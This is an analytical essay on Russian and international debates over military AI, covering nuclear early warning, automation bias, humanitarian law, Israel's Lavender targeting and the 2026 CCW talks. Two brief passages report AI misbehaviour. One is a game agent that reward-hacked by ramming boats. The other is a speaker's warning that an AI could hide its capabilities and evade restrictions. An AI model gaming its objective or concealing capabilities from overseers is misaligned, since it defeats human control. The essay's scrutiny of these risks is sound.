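### Could AI in early warning give leaders more time?

Spindel argues in her introduction that leaders would have longer to think if software recognised an attack sooner. A nuclear missile can reach its target in as little as eight minutes, so every minute saved on processing data is valuable. AI might also catch false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning, because five missiles were too few for a real attack. Spindel thinks an AI system might also have flagged the number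 as unusual.

Spindel writes that all three workshop authors see promise in using AI for early warning. Kozyulin's paper does not support this. He warns that letting AI help assess a situation and respond to threats would increase the risk of unintended conflict. His only favourable remark about early warning is the apparent mistranslation about air and missile defence, and in his Russian slides of 2026 he again credits that improvement to electronic warfare. Spindel may have taken the error for his opinion.

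Horowitz takes the hopeful case seriously but sees several problems with it. There are no records of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. An enemy might also hack or deceive it. People also tend to trust machines too much. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators. A future Petrov with an excellent warning system might be less inclined to doubt it.

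Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people believe a new technology works better than it does. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Their trust comes to match what the system can do only as they gain experience with it. On this view, Kozyulin's worry about the present is justified, but he is wrong to assume the danger must keep growing.

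Horowitz also asks why any military would fully automate early warning, since armies want weapons that work and leaders like to keep control of escalation. This is a good objection to the idea that technology determines what militaries do. Kozyulin's best answer is his remark about the unwitting technical step. An army could end up with full automation in effect, without choosing it, if its officers gradually stop questioning the software's output, and the Skitka experiment suggests that they might.

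Zatsepina is more pessimistic. She accepts that AI could in theory improve warning and communication between rivals, but only with transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which are rare between nuclear powers. She also warns, as Kozyulin does not, that a system built on one side's assumptions about deterrence could work as designed and still misread the other side's signals. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to restraining an opponent and includes active and even pre-emptive measures, while the Western concept centres on the threat of a response.

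None of these authors has evidence from real nuclear systems. Horowitz says so plainly, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has installed. The hopeful argument also depends on leaders using the extra minutes to question the warning. If they trust the machine and use the time to prepare a launch, faster detection will not make anyone safer.

### What nuclear states have promised

According to Horowitz, France, Britain, the United States and China have since said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The three Western states set out their position in a working paper for a UN conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. China made its commitment in Xi Jinping's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, the general who had rejected the dead hand six years earlier,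 cites that agreement as a sign of growing international consensus.

Russia is not on Horowitz's list. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, said that the United States would never leave a decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, and urged Russia and China to say the same. Zatsepina finds an apparent consensus among Russian officials and officers that people should keep full control, but also a continuing debate about automating parts of early warning and nuclear command. According to the yearbook chapter, Russia's official principle is human control over all military technologies. That would cover nuclear weapons, but it commits Russia to less than a specific promise about launch decisions would.

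Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, but Kozyulin thinks machines may take over the assessment of the threat first. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 goes further, requiring a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. But it does not specify how much the person must understand or how long he must have to object, so an officer who approves whatever appears on his screen would meet the requirement.

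Horowitz also thinks that countries with less secure nuclear forces may be less willing to give up automatic launch. If so, the countries whose promises to give it up matter most may be the last to make them.

### A tool or an agent?

PIR Center's experts disagree about whether people should fear the machine itself. PIR Center (2026) reports that at the April 2026 seminar, Kozyulin insisted that AI is merely a tool and that people who fear it really fear the human behind it. His slide on this point refers to *Urfin Jus and His Wooden Soldiers*, a Russian children's book about a carpenter who brings an army of wooden soldiers to life. Yet he had begun the talk by saying that people now carry out commands from AI.

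He can hold both views if the first is about responsibility and the second about practice. A commander may be responsible for an attack even though software chose the target and he only approved it. But then he is legally responsible for something he barely controlled, and calling AI a tool doesn't restore his control.

One of Kozyulin's own examples also counts against the idea that the danger always comes from the person behind the program. He describes how a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game won by ramming other boats and driving the wrong way. Its designers wanted it to race properly but gave it a goal it could reach by other means, so studying their intentions would not have revealed what it would do.

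Tseshkovskaya worries that AI systems may not do what people intend. According to PIR Center (2025), she warned at the December 2025 seminar that a system might realise it had surpassed human intelligence, hide this, and then improve itself repeatedly, faster than people could follow. Commenting on Kozyulin's talk in April, she said that the more intelligent and agent-like a system becomes, the more skilfully it gets around restrictions. If she is right, keeping a person in charge of a nuclear system may not be enough, because that person could be relying on a machine that misleads him.

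When a student asked her whether AI could replace officers, however, she thought complete replacement unlikely in the coming decades, partly because Russia is still working on basic technology and computing capacity. But if AI might improve itself faster than people can comprehend, as she also suggested, she has little basis for a forecast measured in decades.

The forecast already looks too slow for staff work such as comparing reports and drafting plans. Four months after she made it, Kozyulin's slides listed battle management and operational planning among the uses of military agents. Officers do this work today, but agents could take over much of it long before they replace officers completely.

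Machines may still take decades to replace officers completely, because governments can keep officers they no longer strictly need. Some governments, though, may not want to keep them. Horowitz suggests that autocratic leaders who distrust their own soldiers could come to prefer algorithms, which will not disobey an order to use nuclear weapons.

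## What rules for military AI does PIR Center favour, and how close are they to Russian policy?

Kozyulin favours openness about unmanned weapons, human responsibility for what they do, and continued talks within the CCW, the UN convention on inhumane weapons. On most points he is close to the Russian government, and he has moved closer since 2019. But he still leaves open whether autonomous weapons need new binding rules, while Moscow says they do not. He has also suggested an international audit body that Russia would find hard to accept.

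### From data exchange to audits

In his paper for a 2019 workshop held by UNODA, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, Kozyulin wrote that nobody can stop the development of military AI, but that international regulation is "clearly needed". He first asked for a definition of military AI. He argued that it improves known types of weapon, rather than creating a new type, by giving them autonomy, better sensors and reliable communications. If so, states can treat it much as they treat known weapons. He wanted them to publish data on unmanned equipment in their air, land, sea and underwater arsenals, share data on demonstrations of new remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give advance notice of certain military activities.

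His model was the Vienna Document, under which members of the OSCE exchange data on their forces and main weapons. The OSCE is a security organisation that includes Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. The document no longer works between Russia and the West. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops massing near the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying its annual data.

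A revived Vienna Document would still work poorly for AI. A software update can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could count. Kozyulin's definition also covers only weapons, so the information exchange would leave out the software that sorts intelligence and drafts plans, which he considers a separate threat.

In his November 2019 report, Kozyulin was more pessimistic about institutions. He wrote that any forum would do for small steps but none could stop the "technological dictate", so someone had to lead the effort. He saw the United States as the natural leader but thought it unlikely to take the role, and wondered whether Europe might. His model was Jawaharlal Nehru, who called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 as India's prime minister, when the country had no nuclear weapons and could rely only on moral authority. A treaty banning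 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed nine years later, and more than 130 states eventually joined it.

Nehru's example shows that a state without the weapon can start a movement against it. But the 1963 test ban treaty was possible partly because countries could detect each other's tests from a distance. The negotiators left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Limits on autonomous weapons would raise a similar verification problem, because other countries cannot detect a change in a drone's software from a distance.

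Kozyulin is more ambitious in the yearbook chapter on PIR Center's website. He thinks states may one day adopt modular conventions, with technical annexes that update automatically as the technology changes. He also suggests considering audit bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. These bodies would check whether algorithms comply with humanitarian law and ethical requirements.

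He does not explain what the auditors could see or what would happen to a state that failed an audit. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and fairly hard to hide. An auditor of algorithms would need access to secret software, and an army could change that software the day after the audit. Auditors could still check that a state tests its weapons properly before using them, but only if the state wanted them there.

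### Why he thinks a ban is impossible

In his April 2026 slides, Kozyulin names four obstacles to banning autonomous weapons: states do not trust each other, they could not verify a ban, radio links are limited, and enemies jam them. The first two make a treaty hard to conclude and harder to enforce. Limited or jammed radio links also give armies a reason to want autonomy, because an autonomous drone that loses contact with its operator can carry on instead of turning back or crashing.

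He adds that the weapons are hard to define. His examples include ordinary Russian equipment, such as the S-400 air defence system, the Verba shoulder-fired missile, the Kalibr cruise missile and a torpedo. Many such weapons guide themselves once fired, so a careless definition would outlaw much of what armies already own.

These are good arguments against a total ban but weaker ones against rules. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in a protocol that provides for no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none either. The Soviet Union secretly broke that convention on a large scale, which supports Kozyulin's point about trust, yet hardly any government wants to abolish it. States could also forbid some uses of autonomous weapons, such as attacks on people, and limit the rest.

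The verification problem also applies to his own audit bodies. If nobody can verify whether a weapon is autonomous, it is hard to see how an auditor could do the more difficult job of verifying that its algorithm obeys the law.

### Could a machine obey humanitarian law?

Kozyulin also argues that autonomous weapons could obey humanitarian law better than people do. In one slide he breaks four legal duties down into tasks and lists what a machine would need for each:

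| Legal duty | What the weapon must do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants | Recognise the object | Knowledge of the difference between military and civilian, an image library, pattern recognition |
| Keep an attack proportionate | Assess the military advantage, determine the military means, balance them | Ability to assess military advantage, calculation of military means, computing power |
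| Take precautions in attack | Recognise patterns, assess the risk to civilians, rule out strikes on civilians | Knowledge of the difference between military and civilian, knowledge of civilians' needs, computing power |
| Avoid means that cause excessive injury | Determine the minimum means necessary, rule out strikes on civilians | Computing power |

The entry on distinguishing civilians is plausible for tanks but much less so for people. An image library may help a machine recognise a rocket launcher, but it cannot show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, or whether a wounded soldier has given up. According to PIR Center, Tseshkovskaya, commenting on Kozyulin's talk, warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that it is extremely difficult to express all human values in a form a machine can understand.

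More seriously, the entry on proportionality leaves out civilians. The law requires weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, but Kozyulin has the machine weigh that advantage against the means it uses. Elsewhere in the slides he adds that a response must be proportionate to the attack, but that rule concerns self-defence between states, not harm to civilians.

Adding civilians to the table would not satisfy Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Human Rights Watch has long argued that proportionality calls for human judgement and that no formula can replace it. Lives and military advantage have no common unit. How many bystanders may die in an attack on a radar station depends on what the radar is doing that day, what else the army has planned and who happens to be nearby, and the law leaves this to the judgement of a reasonable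 commander. The ICRC holds that the law binds people rather than machines, so people must make these judgements. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) calls on states to establish rules. Kozyulin quotes Human Rights Watch in his slides but does not answer the objection about judgement.

A defender of his view could reply that soldiers also judge proportionality badly, often in seconds and under fire, and that a commander could make the judgement beforehand and give the machine strict limits. This may work for a warship defending itself against missiles on the open sea, but in a city a school bus can arrive between the commander's judgement and the strike.

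Kozyulin's evidence that machines would do better comes from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He cites findings by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others that heavy artillery, Grad and Smerch rockets, cluster munitions, aerial bombs and Scud missiles hit civilian targets. He then lists the drones used in the war, which he calls prototypes of autonomous weapons, and none of them is among the weapons in those findings. He also quotes Peter Maurer, then president of the Red Cross, who said his organisation had not seen a war without violations of the Geneva Conventions in its 157 years.

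Kozyulin's comparison is mainly between accurate and inaccurate weapons, because people also operated most of the drones. It supports the undisputed point that people break the law with inaccurate weapons, but it is weak evidence on whether a machine or a person makes better decisions. He also gives no figures for civilian deaths per strike.

His argument closely follows a paper that the Russian delegation submitted to the CCW talks in March 2019. The delegation claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental and physical state, and moral and religious attitudes. Critics of these weapons value a soldier's compassion. Moral attitudes can also make a soldier crueller, so the Russian claim is not absurd, but a state that removes them from the decision loses a safeguard as well as a source of error. Kozyulin presents this paper alongside an American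 one from 2018, in which the United States likewise claimed that new technology could reduce the risk to civilians.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, which Kozyulin describes in the yearbook chapter, are the best available test of this case. He reports that Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, while Gospel analysed locations and movements and recommended targets. Decisions to attack could take 20 seconds. The systems misidentified people in 10% of cases, and the software allowed the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each presumed militant. In practice, he writes, up to 100 or more civilians died for each militant killed.

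That last figure is almost certainly wrong. It comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and that on several occasions it had authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a single senior commander. The 100 was a limit for a few exceptional targets, not an average. Kozyulin also says that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. Killing even a tenth of them, at 100 civilians each, would have meant 370,000 civilian deaths, several times the toll that Gaza's health ministry has reported for the whole war.

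The limits are disturbing even without the exaggeration. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

People approved the targets and carried out the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But it shows what can happen when an army turns proportionality into a rule a computer can apply. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians per militant is easy to calculate, but it replaces the judgement about each attack that the law requires, so a machine could keep to it perfectly and still help its users break the law.

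Kozyulin concludes that responsibility lies with those who set the parameters, not with the algorithms. This is persuasive, but it undermines his hope that machines will be more lawful than people. According to his slides, Israel also struck banks, schools and universities to turn the population against Hamas. If that is true, better pattern recognition would not have saved these buildings, because people chose them deliberately.

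### Kozyulin's conclusions and the Russian position

According to Kozyulin's chapter, the Russian government holds that existing humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Russia supports human control over all military technology. It opposes any binding treaty on autonomous weapons and any moratorium on developing them, and regards the CCW's expert group as the only suitable forum.

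Kozyulin draws seven conclusions about human control in his April slides, and the first six fit this position well:

1. States cannot ban autonomous weapons or stop their development.
2. Such weapons can comply with international law, and states must make sure that they do.
3. People remain responsible for decisions at every stage of a weapon's life.
4. People keep control, perhaps indirectly. Each state chooses the form of control, but operators must be able to halt a mission in an emergency.
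5. The CCW is the best forum.
6. Ethics, human rights and human dignity are "taken into account but not discussed".
7. The task is to determine whether existing law is sufficient, whether binding rules are needed, and if so which.

The emergency stop is the most concrete of these requirements, but it conflicts with his argument about jamming. If an army wants autonomous drones because its operators will lose contact with them, the operators will also be unable to call them back. Designing the drones to stop whenever they lose contact would solve this, but they would lose much of their military value.

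Kozyulin departs modestly from official policy in his seventh conclusion. He still wants to find out whether existing law is sufficient, while the Russian government has already decided that it is. The gap was wider in 2019, when he called regulation clearly necessary.

Kozyulin's institutional ideas go much further. An audit body with real powers would need a treaty, which Russia opposes, and access to military software that Russia keeps secret. Annexes that update automatically could bind a state to rules it had never approved, while Russia insists on its sovereign right to develop its own defence technology. Kozyulin does not acknowledge this conflict. He sets out the official position without criticising it, then suggests the audit bodies in the next part of the chapter without explaining how Russia could accept them.

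His views on ethics have changed more. In 2019 he warned that the Russian military's habit of postponing moral questions could intensify the arms race, and he thought it led Russian civil society to pay little attention to human control. His sixth conclusion in 2026 is much closer to the government's view that too much attention to ethics and human rights is inappropriate in these talks. He may only be describing how diplomats proceed, since the slide does not specify who declines to discuss ethics, but he lists it among his own conclusions and does not repeat his earlier warning.

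### UN votes and the REAIM summits

Russia has defended its position by voting against new UN initiatives. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against it. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the sponsors had ignored the use of such weapons for legitimate defence.

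Kozyulin's slide on resolution 79/239 appears to merge two resolutions. He writes that the General Assembly adopted 79/239 on 2 December 2024, that the resolution launched consultations among governments and called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and that both Russia and the United States opposed it. But the resolution adopted on 2 December was 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons, which provided for consultations in New York. The Assembly adopted 79/239, on military AI in general, on 24 December. That resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for states' views, but it did not start work on a treaty. The 2026 deadline came from Secretary-General António Guterres. Russia voted against both resolutions and the United States voted for both, so the slide makes Russia look less isolated than it was.

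Russia objected that 79/239 undermined the CCW's expert group and imposed criteria for "responsible use" that came from groups such as the EU and the G7. It has similar objections to REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action and a global commission of experts. Kozyulin says Russia was not invited to it. About 60 countries supported an action plan at the second, in Seoul in 2024. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, moved from declarations towards standards and procedures and emphasised meaningful human control.

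None of this is binding. But REAIM covers military AI as a whole, including the command and intelligence software that worries Kozyulin, while the CCW group discusses only autonomous weapons. Kozyulin calls the CCW the best forum, although it doesn't cover two of the three threats he identifies.

### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's work. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Their role was close to the one Kozyulin had wanted a new Nehru to play, and Russia was their main opponent.

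The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two that morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

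The United States also wanted a weak text. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia gave up very little, since it had opposed any binding instrument and accepted work on an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. The new mandate is close to Kozyulin's seventh conclusion because governments now have two years to work out which rules they want and whether any should be binding.

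His preference for the CCW looks harder to defend. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text. This suits a government that wants no treaty, but it is a serious drawback for someone who has proposed international audits. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. They could do so without Russia's consent, for instance through the General Assembly, but such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
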